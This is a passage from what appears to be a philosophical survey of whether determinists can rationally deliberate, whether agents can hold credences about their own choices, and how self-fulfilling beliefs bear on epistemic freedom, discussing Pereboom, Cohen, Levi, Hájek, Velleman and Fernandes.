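- If I judged it best to leave by the right door, I would leave by the right door.

He knows that one of them is false, because one door will stay shut whatever he judges.

The determinist at the fork in the path believes that the past and the laws already guarantee which path she will take, though she doesn't know which it is. But she also believes that the past determines her path through her thinking. If she goes left, it will be because she judged the left path best, and if she had judged the right path best, she would have gone right. Both conditionals can be true even though determinism ensures that she will make only one of the two judgements. If Pereboom is right, the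 determinist is like Moore's criminal, whose choice made a difference, and the man in the room is like Moore's sick man, whose choice made none.

Kapitan and Pereboom reject premise 1 if "can" has the same meaning as in premise 2, and Nelkin offers a similar way out. They accept that a deliberator believes she can take each option, in the weaker sense that for all she knows she will take it and that her thinking will decide the matter. Caruso, who adopts Pereboom's conditions, adds a Moore-style proof. He deliberated rationally that morning about what to wear while believing in determinism, and he claims to be more certain of these facts than of any philosophical argument against them. He concludes that rational deliberation and belief in determinism are compatible. But, as Caruso recognises, an incompatibilist can grant that he deliberated and deny that his beliefs were consistent, so the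 two conditions are still needed to show that they were.

### Betty and the neuroscientists

Cohen tries to show that the conditions are too weak by describing someone who meets them and still cannot rationally deliberate. Betty is choosing between two buttons. The left gives her $1,000, and the right gives $1,000 to Oxfam. She has debts and wants the money, but she knows Oxfam would help people who are much worse off. She is often but not always selfish.

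Betty also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will use a radio-like device either to strengthen her selfish tendencies for a moment, so that she presses the left button, or to weaken them, so that she presses the right one. They will not change her judgement about what she has most reason to do. She doesn't know how the coin landed. As she sees it, these are the possibilities:

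| | She judges it best to give to Oxfam | She judges it best to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness strengthened | She keeps the money | She keeps the money |
| Selfishness weakened | She gives to Oxfam | She gives to Oxfam |

Cohen argues that Betty meets every condition that deliberation compatibilists have proposed. She has no idea which button she will press, so both options are open as far as she knows. She believes that she would press whichever button she decided to press, as Kapitan's efficacy condition requires. She can believe that her deliberation explains her decision, because a passing burst of selfishness is an ordinary part of deliberation wherever it comes from. And she can believe that under *normal* conditions she would act on her judgement, as Pereboom's efficacy condition requires. Yet Cohen thinks she can't rationally deliberate about which to press. Nelkin had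 the same reaction to a similar case, although Cohen thinks Nelkin would say that such an agent does not meet Nelkin's own condition.

Besides appealing to intuition, Cohen defends a principle that he calls *Causal Influence*. According to this principle, an agent cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit an event if she believes that someone else will do one of two things, that one of them would guarantee the event and the other would prevent it, and that she can't contribute to which he does. For example, Alex is watching billiards live on television, and a shot to the left will pocket one ball while a shot to the right will pocket another. Alex can't affect the shot, so he can't deliberate about which ball to let fall. Betty can't affect the neuroscientists' decision either, and their decision guarantees which button she will press.

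Cohen then varies Betty's beliefs. In one version, she believes the neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the next, she believes her community's training shaped her reasoning to lead her to one particular button. In the last, she is an ordinary person who believes in determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between any version and the one before it, and concludes that the ordinary determinist can't rationally deliberate either. The sequence copies an argument of Pereboom's own, which moves from a manipulated killer to an ordinary one to show that determinism rules out moral responsibility.

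Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate in all four versions. He thinks the comparison with Alex fails because nothing Alex thinks or does affects which ball falls, whereas Betty's decision causes her button to go down. He argues that the only causal influence rational deliberation requires is that the action's causes pass through the agent's own decision-making. Cohen had foreseen that someone might exempt the agent's own decisions from Causal Influence. He called the exemption ad hoc, but expected compatibilists to disagree and described the result as a stalemate. Caruso does disagree, but he accepts Pereboom's argument about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a stronger kind of control than deliberation does.

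The billiards match gives Cohen's principle less support than he needs. Alex also fails the efficacy condition, because his judgment about what is best would make no difference at the table, so a compatibilist can explain the case without the principle. If the principle covered impersonal causes as well as other agents, it would directly imply that a determinist can't deliberate. Accepting the principle for one's own decisions comes close to accepting Cohen's conclusion.

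Caruso grants for the sake of argument that Betty meets both of Pereboom's conditions, but the table gives a reason to doubt it. In each row of the table, Betty presses the same button whatever she judges best. She therefore knows that, as things actually are, one of these conditionals is false: "if I judged it best to keep the money, I would keep it" and "if I judged it best to give it away, I would give it away". The man in the room knows the same about his doors. Betty meets Pereboom's condition only because it concerns what she would do in normal circumstances, and she believes that hers are abnormal. If that were enough, the man could meet it too, by saying that doors normally open. Pereboom's defenders have to explain why a lock counts against the man when weakness of will does not count against the millionaire, and then whether the neuroscientists are more like the lock or more like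 weakness of will.

Cohen also considers a version of the efficacy condition that avoids the word "normal". It requires the agent to believe only that if she judged an option best, she *might* take it on that basis as things actually are. Betty meets this condition. On a natural reading, the man in the room does too, because the door he judged best might be the unlocked one. The weaker condition therefore doesn't explain the case that philosophers introduced efficacy to explain.

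A compatibilist who agrees with Cohen about Betty could instead require the agent to believe that her present judgement makes a difference to what she will do. Betty, as Cohen first describes her, doesn't meet this requirement, but an ordinary determinist normally does. Cohen would answer that he designed the four versions so that Betty's beliefs about what would happen in slightly different circumstances don't differ in any relevant way from one version to another. But if Betty in the last version also believes that her judgement will make no difference, she believes something that determinism doesn't imply.

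Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, objects that Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a scenario in which deliberating would be irrational and one that a deliberation compatibilist would accept. The problem with "normal conditions" is one point at which such an explanation could fail. If Widerker is right, Pereboom has not identified what makes deliberation irrational in some cases where the agent doesn't know what she will do. That would be a serious gap in the most developed compatibilist account, but it would not show that premise 1 is true.

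### Deciding without believing that one can

Van Inwagen wrote that all philosophers who have thought about deliberation agree that it requires a belief that the action is possible. In *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Neil Levy denies that deliberation requires this belief. He rejects the incompatibilist reading of premise 1 and also a minimal version that is neutral about whether the ability is compatible with determinism.

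Two examples give his denial some support. Chevarie-Cossette describes James, who is deciding which of two streets to take to work. James has no belief about whether either street is blocked, but he assumes for practical purposes that both are clear, and this isn't irrational. Nielsen's example is a climber whose hand is trapped under a boulder and who will die unless he cuts it off. He may doubt that he can go through with it, but it would be irrational of him not to consider it. Even Cohen, who thinks that determinists can't rationally deliberate, says that premise 1 appears to be false, because believing that one *might* be able to do something seems to be enough.

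A determinist could have consistent beliefs and still find it hard to deliberate with them. In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) argues that compatibilists must also show that believing in determinism does not put a deliberator under great psychological strain. He thinks earlier examples failed to show this, and offers a new one intended to show it.

Chevarie-Cossette gives up premise 1 but argues that a weaker premise raises the same problem for the determinist. The weaker premise is that someone deliberating rationally between two options must not believe that one of them is something she cannot do. James meets this condition, as does anyone with no opinion about free will, but the determinist does not.

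Chevarie-Cossette argues for the weaker premise from the claim that deliberation aims at a decision. If it does, an agent can't rationally deliberate between two options unless she could rationally decide on one of them. It sounds absurd to say "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", and he thinks this is because decisions are for planning, and nobody can plan around something she believes she can't do. Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim, and believes that she can't do one of them. If she decides to run, she may go on to predict that she will run, and infer that she can. But until she makes that prediction, she has decided on something that she thinks may well be impossible for her. She can also remain in this position for longer. If she decides to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't go, her own theory commits her to suspecting that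 she can't.

Skye can answer that the sentence about swimming is absurd only because it implies that the decision would have no effect. Her decision to run would have an effect, so it doesn't have this problem. Chevarie-Cossette replies that she is now using "can" to mean "would, if I decided to". In that sense she *can* do things she won't do, so she is no longer a leeway sceptic. He considers it ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for freedom.

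That charge is open to doubt. McCarthy and Hayes accepted several senses of "can", and one that concerns what her decision would bring about is obviously useful to a deliberator. Skye's own view is also less paradoxical when she states it in full: "I shall run, though for all I know the past has already ruled it out." She and Chevarie-Cossette still disagree about whether she can rationally decide to run while believing this.

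## Whether an agent can assign a probability to the choice it is making

Pereboom's openness condition rules out certainty about which option one will take, but it allows lesser degrees of confidence. A diner who hasn't decided between red and white wine isn't certain which she will order, but she may think, given her habits, that red is more likely. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it makes no sense to say that a decision maker has such probabilities. Isaac Levi came to a similar view, which he summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

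An *act credence* is an agent's credence, while she deliberates, that she will take a given option. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two forms of the thesis:

- *Weak thesis:* an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1.
- *Strong thesis:* an agent who is choosing has no act credences at all.

According to the strong thesis, the diner must not assign a 70 per cent probability to choosing red wine while she is deciding. The waiter may do so, and so may she before she starts to deliberate.

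Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects that this weak thesis is false as stated. A deliberator can be certain that she will take exactly one of her options, and so already assigns probability 1 to a prediction about her choice. He admits that this is a quibble, but he also points out that an event with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads fails to settle at one half is 0, yet this could happen. Similarly, an agent with infinitely many equally likely options might give each a probability of 0 and still regard each as possible. Levi's own weak thesis is that every option must be a *serious possibility*, meaning that it is consistent with everything the agent fully believes. For a short list of options, the two versions are nearly equivalent.

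Levi's requirement is still demanding. It implies that if an agent is sure she won't take the five-dollar bill, taking it is not an option for her, even if she believes it is in her power. Rabinowicz calls this controversial and mentions a milder condition, which rules out the option only if she also believes she wouldn't take it even after serious thought. A man may be sure he won't move abroad only because he never thinks about it, and moving could still become an option for him if he did.

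The strong thesis also restricts the agent's credences about things other than her own actions. In Newcomb's problem, suppose she is 99 per cent confident that the prediction is right, whichever option she takes. If p is her credence that she will take only the opaque box, her credence that it contains the million must be 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). Her credence in the million therefore determines p. If it is 0.5, for example, p is also 0.5. So if she may not have a credence about her choice, she may not have one about the million either. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually pose it, is not a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz thinks the consequences are less serious, because an agent can have credences about what would follow from each option without having a credence in the option itself. Levi agrees that the thesis is compatible with a theory built on such conditional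 credences, but he thinks it rules out Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory.

### Bets on one's own action

Both Spohn and Levi rely on the idea that a person's bets reveal her credences. Someone who will pay at most 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. The most she will pay, divided by what the bet returns, is her *betting rate*.

Suppose an agent is choosing between option A, which is worth 10 to her, and option B, which is worth 9. Someone offers her a bet that costs 0.9S and pays the stake S if she does B, so she gains 0.1S if she takes the bet and does B. The table shows what she ends up with for a small stake and a large one.

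| | Stake 5, price 4.5 | Stake 20, price 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the bet and does B | 9.5 | 11 |
| Accepts the bet and does A | 5.5 | −8 |
| Refuses the bet and does A | 10 | 10 |
| Refuses the bet and does B | 9 | 9 |

Accepting the bet and doing B is her best option only if the gain of 0.1S exceeds 1, the amount by which A is better than B. So she refuses at a stake of 5 and accepts at a stake of 20, although the odds are the same. If her betting measured a credence in B, that credence would be below 0.9 in the first case and above 0.9 in the second. By contrast, someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 would refuse a bet on rain at this price whatever the stake, because she would lose 0.2S on average. Spohn concluded that an agent's willingness to bet on her own act depends on the gain and reveals no credence.

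Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same result in the model of belief that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. Ramsey inferred an agent's credences from her choices among gambles. Liu and Price compare these choices to a row of switches that the agent sets as she likes. A gamble on a switch's position only adds a reward for setting it that way, so her response shows what she wants but doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to set it that way.

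Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument requires the agent to be certain that she will do B if she accepts the large bet. Suppose she thinks she might accept it and then do A out of habit. If p is the probability that she does B after accepting, accepting is worth 11p − 8(1 − p), which exceeds 10 only if p is above about 0.95. So she has to be confident that she will do B before she can treat the gain as decisive. If she is certain that she will act rationally, and she knows which action is rational, her certainty violates even the weak thesis.

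Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. Before anyone offers the large bet, the agent thinks B unlikely. Once she has the offer, she expects to accept it and do B, so the offer raises her credence in B. A bet can't measure a credence if offering the bet changes it. Rabinowicz accepts this reasoning and agrees that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options. But he infers that credences are not always betting rates, rather than that she has no credences about her own acts. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) gives a supporting example. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about the bet. The bet would destroy his confidence, but that doesn't show that he had none before.

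Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), likewise argues that the case for the strong thesis relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Rabinowicz partly improves the measurement by having the agent commit herself to a bet at a fixed price and stake without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If she has no idea which, the commitment gives her no extra reason to do the act or to avoid it. If she also judges the commitment by the worse of its two expected values, she will accept only when the price divided by the stake equals her credence that she will do the act. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that she would decline under other rules for choosing under ignorance, including one of Levi's. An act credence could therefore have some connection with betting, though not one that an experimenter could easily use.

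### A bet on the better option

Levi instead considers offering the same agent a bet on A, the better option. If she accepts it and does A, she gets 10, plus the stake, minus the price. She can therefore pay any price up to the full stake and still do at least as well as without the bet, so her betting rate for A is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will do A. By Levi's weak thesis, B is then no longer one of her options. Every inferior option would cease to be an option in this way before she could reject it, so a rule such as "maximise expected value" would never exclude anything. Levi thinks that rules of choice must sometimes exclude an available option, so he says the agent should do without act credences.

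According to Rabinowicz, this shows only that she is willing to do A and take the bet together. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will change lanes, she should not accelerate. Similarly, an agent who doubts at all that she will do A should not pay the full stake for a bet on it. Levi answers that this doubt does not arise in his example, because "take the bet and do A" is a single option that she controls. He holds that if she has to consider the bet on its own, she is predicting and no longer deliberating.

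Even if Levi is right about that, Hájek argues that the next step does not follow, because an agent may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to work out which choice is rational. Until she has done so, the inferior options are serious possibilities for her. If she could see the answer at once, she would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek also doubts that a rational agent should be certain of her own rationality, since her evidence for it is never conclusive.

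Levi's conclusion is more modest than his slogan suggests. He says his argument assumes that credences are betting rates, and he accepts that an agent can have act credences without contradicting herself. He objects to using them to calculate the expected values of her options. If they are not used this way, he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product that has no effect on her deliberation.

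### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn had a simpler argument that act credences are useless. A decision maker chooses the act whose expected results she likes most, however likely she thinks she is to choose it. Taking the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars whether she is almost sure she will take it or almost sure she won't. Since neither her choices nor her preferences reveal an act credence, Spohn saw no sense in attributing one to her.

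Joyce agrees with the premise about value. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes his general formula, which covers both evidential and causal decision theory:

Exp(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) × u(A, S).

To find the expected value of act A, the agent takes each possible state S of the world, multiplies its probability on the supposition that she does A by the utility of doing A in that state, and adds the results. The probability that she does A does not appear in the formula. Joyce holds that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, but he sees no reason to prevent it by banning agents from assigning probabilities to their own acts, because the formula already prevents it by leaving those probabilities out. He also thinks that agency requires beliefs about one's own acts, a claim connected with his view that a decision is itself a belief.

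The rule about fallacies may have exceptions. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives the example of Bob, who enjoys acting against predictions, including his own. If Bob was likely to order red wine, he can reasonably treat that as a reason to order white. But the prediction matters because he wants to defy it, so it affects the utilities in the formula. This exception doesn't give act credences a general role in choosing.

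Rabinowicz gives three answers to the objection that act credences are useless. First, he asks why an agent should discard a credence that does her no harm. She still has the evidence for it when she starts to deliberate, and deliberating gives her no new evidence against it. Second, act credences can save effort, because an agent can spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. Third, in some problems an agent's growing inclination towards an option gives her information about how it would turn out, which may change her inclination. Spohn replied that the second and third points concern the process of deliberating, which decision theory doesn't describe. His reply defends his claim about decision models, but it doesn't show that the person deliberating has no act credences.

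Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott to make a similar point. In the standard theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, how much an agent likes a state of the world plays no part in her choice if her choice can't affect it. Yet people still have preferences about such states, including tomorrow's weather. Hájek adds that some later theories do use act credences. In Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, an agent repeatedly calculates the values of her options and raises her credence in those that look better than her present mixture of inclinations, until she settles on one. This is evidence that act credences can be useful to a theorist, but it doesn't show that real deliberators have them. Hájek's best arguments for that come from particular cases.

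### The unknown agent and the worried wife

Hájek imagines someone reading a detailed description of an agent who faces a decision. The reader learns the agent's options, tastes and habits, and forms a credence about what the agent will choose. She then discovers that she is the agent. The strong thesis requires her to give up her credence, which seems odd, since she has only gained information. In another version, there are two agents, and the reader knows she is one of them but not which. To be sure of obeying the strong thesis, she would have to refuse to estimate what either agent will do, even if she is 99.9 per cent likely to be the first.

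In another of his examples, Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will be worried would fix his credence that he will go to Iraq, so the strong thesis forbids him to estimate how likely she is to worry. It also forbids him to estimate what his twin will do, if he is sure that the twin will choose as he does. A defender can accept these results, but then ordinary deliberation leaves agents without credences about many things they aren't deciding.

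The gaps conflict with standard rules of probability. On the usual view, an agent changes her credences only by taking in new evidence. Under the strong thesis, her credence in an act disappears when she starts deliberating, even if she has learned nothing new, and returns when she finishes. Hájek also finds it easy to compare how likely his options are while choosing among them. While deciding about wine, he judges that he is more likely to have red than to have red followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. A defender of the strong thesis would have to explain these judgements without act credences.

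### The detective in the garden

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. In their example, a detective, Marple, was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. She is now between credences, because it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent confident and she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure. If she believes that the butler will kill again if he is guilty, her credence in another murder is suspended too, much like Hájek's credence about his wife. Liu and Price regard deliberation as another kind of updating, in which the agent updates her view of what she will do.

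The comparison explains how a rational person can have a gap, but it doesn't show that she must. Before she has finished thinking, Marple may have to tell the cook whether to lock the kitchen door that night, and to give a sensible answer she needs at least a rough idea of how dangerous the butler is. Rabinowicz records a similar remark by Howard Sobel, that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion. The cases also differ because Marple is updating on new evidence, whereas a person can start to deliberate without any.

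A further argument from Liu and Price starts from an idea that the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I search my memory for evidence about myself, but if they ask whether I believe that it is raining now, I look out of the window. I answer the question about my present belief by answering a question about the weather. Moran thinks that choice works the same way. When I ask myself "What am I going to do now?", I consider the reasons for and against each option, decide, and learn from my decision what I will do.

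Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. Here the second question only repeats the first, because the natural way for him to find out is to decide. On this view, an agent cannot deliberate about an act and predict it from evidence at the same time.

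The resulting thesis is much narrower than the strong one. It allows an agent to know what she will do by deciding, and to be partly confident because she has partly decided. It excludes an act credence that she bases, while deciding, on evidence about herself, such as her past orders. It also resolves the case of the unknown agent. When the reader discovers that the description is about her, she becomes able to settle the question by deciding, and that displaces her forecast.

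Hájek argued that an agent's special access to her own mind should make her better placed than an onlooker to assign a credence to her choice. She may notice a slight inclination towards red wine that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price can treat this inclination as a partial decision. Their case is weaker when the evidence is a long record of past behaviour. A guest who has ordered toast on a hundred mornings doesn't forget this when the owner asks for his order. Transparency explains why he shouldn't consult the record to decide what he wants, but it is less clear why the record can't still make him confident that he will want toast.

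### Running a marathon

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks examples about wine and toast are too easy, because people have no trouble carrying out such decisions. She takes a harder case from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training. She has kept about 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise, so her evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance that she will keep this one. If she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but if she believes she won't give up, she goes against her evidence.

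Vavova compares her with a woman who keeps all her resolutions but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which she has a 30 per cent chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first woman would be wrong to think about her chances as the second does, because it is up to her whether she keeps training, whereas the second woman has no control over the lottery. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The first woman's record still matters, because it gives her reason to expect the training to be difficult and to plan for that, perhaps by finding people to train with.

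On this view the agent keeps her act credences, but they have a different role while she deliberates. To develop the view, Vavova suggests that the first woman's credence in failure might be lower than the record indicates, or that she might treat the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. The difficulty for both suggestions is that the woman's earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she broke most of them. Unless something has changed, she has no obvious reason to expect a better result just because this one is up to her.

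The strong thesis also covers only part of the example. If the woman fails, it will be through choices she makes on cold mornings months from now, and Levi lets an agent assign probabilities to her later choices. He could therefore say that she can be 70 per cent confident that she will give up, as long as she has no credence about whether she will make the resolution today. This doesn't solve Vavova's problem of how the woman can sincerely resolve to run, but that problem would exist even if the strong thesis were false.

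### How much of the dispute is about words

If a credence is a disposition to bet at fixed odds, nobody in this debate has shown that a deliberating agent has one about her present options, and Rabinowicz concedes that she has no such disposition. If a credence is any state that represents how likely she thinks an act is, Levi concedes that she can have one. Liu and Price trace the disagreement between Joyce and Levi to a similar difference over what counts as a belief. Joyce, unlike Levi, counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so his deliberators have credences about their own acts. Joyce also holds that a deliberator is entitled to ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, which is close to what Liu and Price want to save from Levi's thesis.

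The word "deliberation" is also ambiguous. Suppose the traveller will choose between Italy and Iraq on Friday and has been deliberating since Monday. On Wednesday his brother asks whether to keep the week of the trip free to stay with the traveller's wife. "There's about a one in five chance I'll go to Iraq" is a sensible and useful answer. If the strong thesis covers the whole period since Monday, it rules out that answer. If it covers only the moment of choosing, because Friday's choice is a future one until then, he may give the answer, but the thesis doesn't apply to most of what people call deliberation.

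Hájek still has a real disagreement with Liu and Price about whether an agent can use her record as evidence of what she is about to choose while she is choosing it. He thinks she can, and they think choosing rules this out. Hájek's cases are a strong argument against a complete ban on act credences. Transparency supports a narrower conclusion, that an agent shouldn't let a forecast replace her decision.

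The case of an agent that is certain what it will choose, such as one that can prove it will take the ten-dollar bill, is harder to settle. On Levi's view, once the agent has the proof, taking the five is no longer an option, so it has nothing left to choose. Hájek replies that someone who is certain she will choose red wine is still able to choose white, and can still check whether red is the better choice. They disagree about what makes something an option, and the arguments about bets and usefulness don't settle that question. Even if Hájek is right, an evidential decision theorist still needs a way around the 0/0 problem before she can make that check.

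## Predictions of one's own choice that make themselves true or false

Several philosophers think an agent can be certain what it will choose and still have a choice to make, because a belief about one's own choice, unlike a belief about the weather, may affect whether it comes true. For example, believing that one will go to bed may make one more likely to go. If so, an agent could have strong evidence that it will do one thing and still turn out right if it concluded that it would do another. In other cases, predicting a choice gives the agent a reason not to make it.

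An agent has *epistemic freedom* when its evidence does not dictate what it will believe or decide about its own action. Alison Fernandes compares three accounts of this freedom in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*. Each can be used to explain why people seem free when they deliberate, without assuming that their choices are undetermined.

### Decisions as beliefs

Tamsin is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and has some motive for each. David Velleman, who set out his account most fully in 1989, holds that she also has a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This desire gives her an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will go to bed, the extra motive may be enough to make her go. Velleman holds that her decision *is* this belief, provided she knows that the belief will cause the act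 it predicts.

Tamsin could equally have believed that she would stay up, and then she would have stayed up. So she can make either of two incompatible predictions without risk of error. This freedom has limits, because if she has evidence that someone has glued her to her armchair, or that she hardly wants to go to bed, she may not know that believing she will go would get her there.

Velleman adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to show how far the freedom extends. A doctor announces where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor says. Suppose the doctor has conclusive evidence that the patient will go to the operating theatre, including evidence that he himself is about to say so. His total evidence rules out the X-ray department. But he also knows that the nurse does as he says, so he knows that if he announced "X-ray", he would be right. Velleman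 concludes that the doctor has a licence to predict what his total evidence disproves. This is consistent, because a prediction that is false as things stand may still be one that would come true if he made it. Tamsin is in a similar position when she decides, except that she both makes the prediction and carries it out.

In a passage Holton quotes in the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman distinguishes two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present and the laws of nature do not fix how it will turn out. It is epistemically open if they do not fix how we must describe it to be right. Velleman thinks we mistake epistemic openness for causal openness.

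James Joyce and Jenann Ismael also identify decisions with beliefs, but on their view Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she *decides* to go to bed. They compare this to promising. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, not a report of an earlier promise or the cause of a later one, and in the same way the belief constitutes the decision. If Tamsin falls asleep in her chair the moment she has made up her mind, her belief is false on Velleman's account, because she never went to bed, but true on Joyce and Ismael's, because she did decide to go.

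Joyce says that a decision-maker is never "hemmed in" by her evidence, and Ismael says that deciding overrides whatever information the agent already had about her decision. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) uses a similar idea to answer Richard Jeffrey, who had come to think that people facing Newcomb's problem know too much about how their acts correlate with the prediction to see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replies that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are so close to the causes of those acts that she can create new evidence, which outweighs the old correlations.

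Ignorance accounts make the much weaker claim that a deliberating agent seems free partly because her beliefs leave open how she will decide. Fernandes builds such an account from Levi's condition that every option be a serious possibility and Kapitan's condition that the agent's beliefs not imply what she will do. Her account does not identify decisions with beliefs, and it lets the agent assign probabilities to her options. In her doctoral dissertation, *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) adds that the agent's decision must settle what she will do, though her beliefs must not settle her decision.

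The accounts disagree about a case in which a reliable informant tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she believes it. Velleman, Joyce and Ismael hold that she can still sensibly deliberate about whether to go, while an ignorance account implies that she can't. Huw Price has suggested that the two approaches express one idea, since an agent who can overrule a piece of evidence should stop treating it as evidence. Fernandes objects that the informant is just as reliable as before, even if Tamsin is entitled to overrule the prediction.

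### Fernandes's objections

The informant is also a problem for Velleman. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her she will go to bed, and she believes it, though she would otherwise have stayed up. Because she wants to do what she expects to do, she goes to bed. Her belief has made itself true, and she may know this. A belief that she will take a bath could make itself true in the same way. She therefore has the same licence over these beliefs as over her decisions, although the beliefs came from ordinary evidence. But people don't feel free to choose what to believe on someone's word. If the licence covers both these beliefs and decisions, it can't explain why only decisions seem free. A parallel case, in which the partner tells Tamsin what she will *decide*, works against Joyce and Ismael.

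A defender could require the belief to come from the agent's desires and not from evidence. Fernandes answers that coming from a desire does nothing to justify a belief, so justification would no longer explain the feeling of freedom. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can have two parts. A defender could say that Tamsin's desires make the belief a decision, while the licence explains why contrary evidence doesn't stop her. The defender does have to give up the claim that the licence explains the whole feeling.

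Fernandes's second objection, which she considers more serious, concerns whether the licence exists. Tamsin's son Carlo has noticed that Santa always brings him what he believes he will get, within reason. In fact, his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believed that he would get a toy bear, he would get one, and his belief would then be true and well supported. But that doesn't justify him in concluding now that a bear is coming, even if he works out his mother's role. Fernandes holds that whether someone may form a belief depends on the evidence she has, not on the evidence she would have after forming it. Before Tamsin decides, she doesn't have evidence for each of two incompatible predictions.

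Velleman saw no reason for the rules of evidence to forbid a belief that is sure to be true once we form it, since those rules are there to help us reach the truth. Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, finds an ambiguity in this argument. Suppose an eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You will be right whether you believe that you will be one or that you won't. Either belief will do if the aim is to *acquire a true belief*. But if the aim is to *believe what is true*, you need to know whether you will be a millionaire, and you can't learn that from the fact that either belief would be true. Antill thinks that belief has the second aim, and concludes that we are neither permitted nor able to settle such questions by what we would like to be true.

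Antill also lists several philosophers who accept some or all of Velleman's position. One of them, Thomas Raleigh, is willing to assess beliefs by their results. A defender of Velleman who follows Raleigh is consistent, but must then say that Carlo is permitted to believe in the bear.

Another defence does not appeal to evidence. Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) compares someone who predicts that she will lose a match with someone who decides to throw it. Both conclude that they will lose, the first from evidence that her opponent is better and the second from what she sees as reasons to lose. Hieronymi thinks people have a default entitlement to rely on their own agency, so the second player can go straight from her reasons for losing to the view that she will lose. This explains how someone can make a decision without evidence about what she will do. But the entitlement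 lasts only until something shows it to be mistaken, so it gives no general licence to contradict conclusive evidence.

Fernandes traces both of her objections to an assumption that agents can form beliefs at will. In one example, Raamy is so stubborn that he would swim into a certain river if he believed he would. The river is full of crocodiles, and he is too frightened even to imagine himself in it. He knows that the belief would make itself true, but also that he can't form it. Velleman's conditions imply that he is free with respect to swimming, yet he won't feel free to swim. His case resembles that of the man with the red sweets, and "she would be right if she believed it" has the same gap as Moore's analysis of "could", since it must also be true that she *could* believe it.

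Fernandes goes through what this "could" might mean:

- It might mean that nothing causally determines which belief the agent forms. Then the account relies on the mysterious freedom that it set out to avoid.
- It might mean that the belief is compatible with everything else she believes. Then her ignorance explains her freedom.
- It might mean that her beliefs respond to her desires. But Velleman wants her to seem free to act against even her strongest desires.
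- It might stand for a basic ability to form one belief or another. Then she already has a basic ability to decide, and the theory of self-fulfilling beliefs adds nothing.

A defender could reply that Tamsin needs no special ability. She weighs her reasons, and the weighing produces one belief or the other, much as the chess program's search produces one move. That seems right about how decisions come about, but it implies that her sense of having alternatives comes from the weighing. The self-fulfilling belief would then explain only why a forecast of her decision need not end the weighing.

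### Certain of the decision before making it

Ignorance accounts avoid these objections because they do not require anyone to form beliefs against the evidence. But they have trouble accounting for people who are sure what they will decide and haven't decided yet. Hieronymi describes a woman whose best friend is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and believes that she will. But the decision is momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend predicts she will. She does not need to suspend her belief as she works towards the decision. If anything, her growing sense of the reasons confirms that her friend knows her well.

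Hieronymi argues that a decision requires the future to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision, not in the sense that it is uncertain. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness that nothing she does will affect, so she has nothing to decide about it even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption does depend on what she decides, yet she is certain of it, partly because she is certain of her decision.

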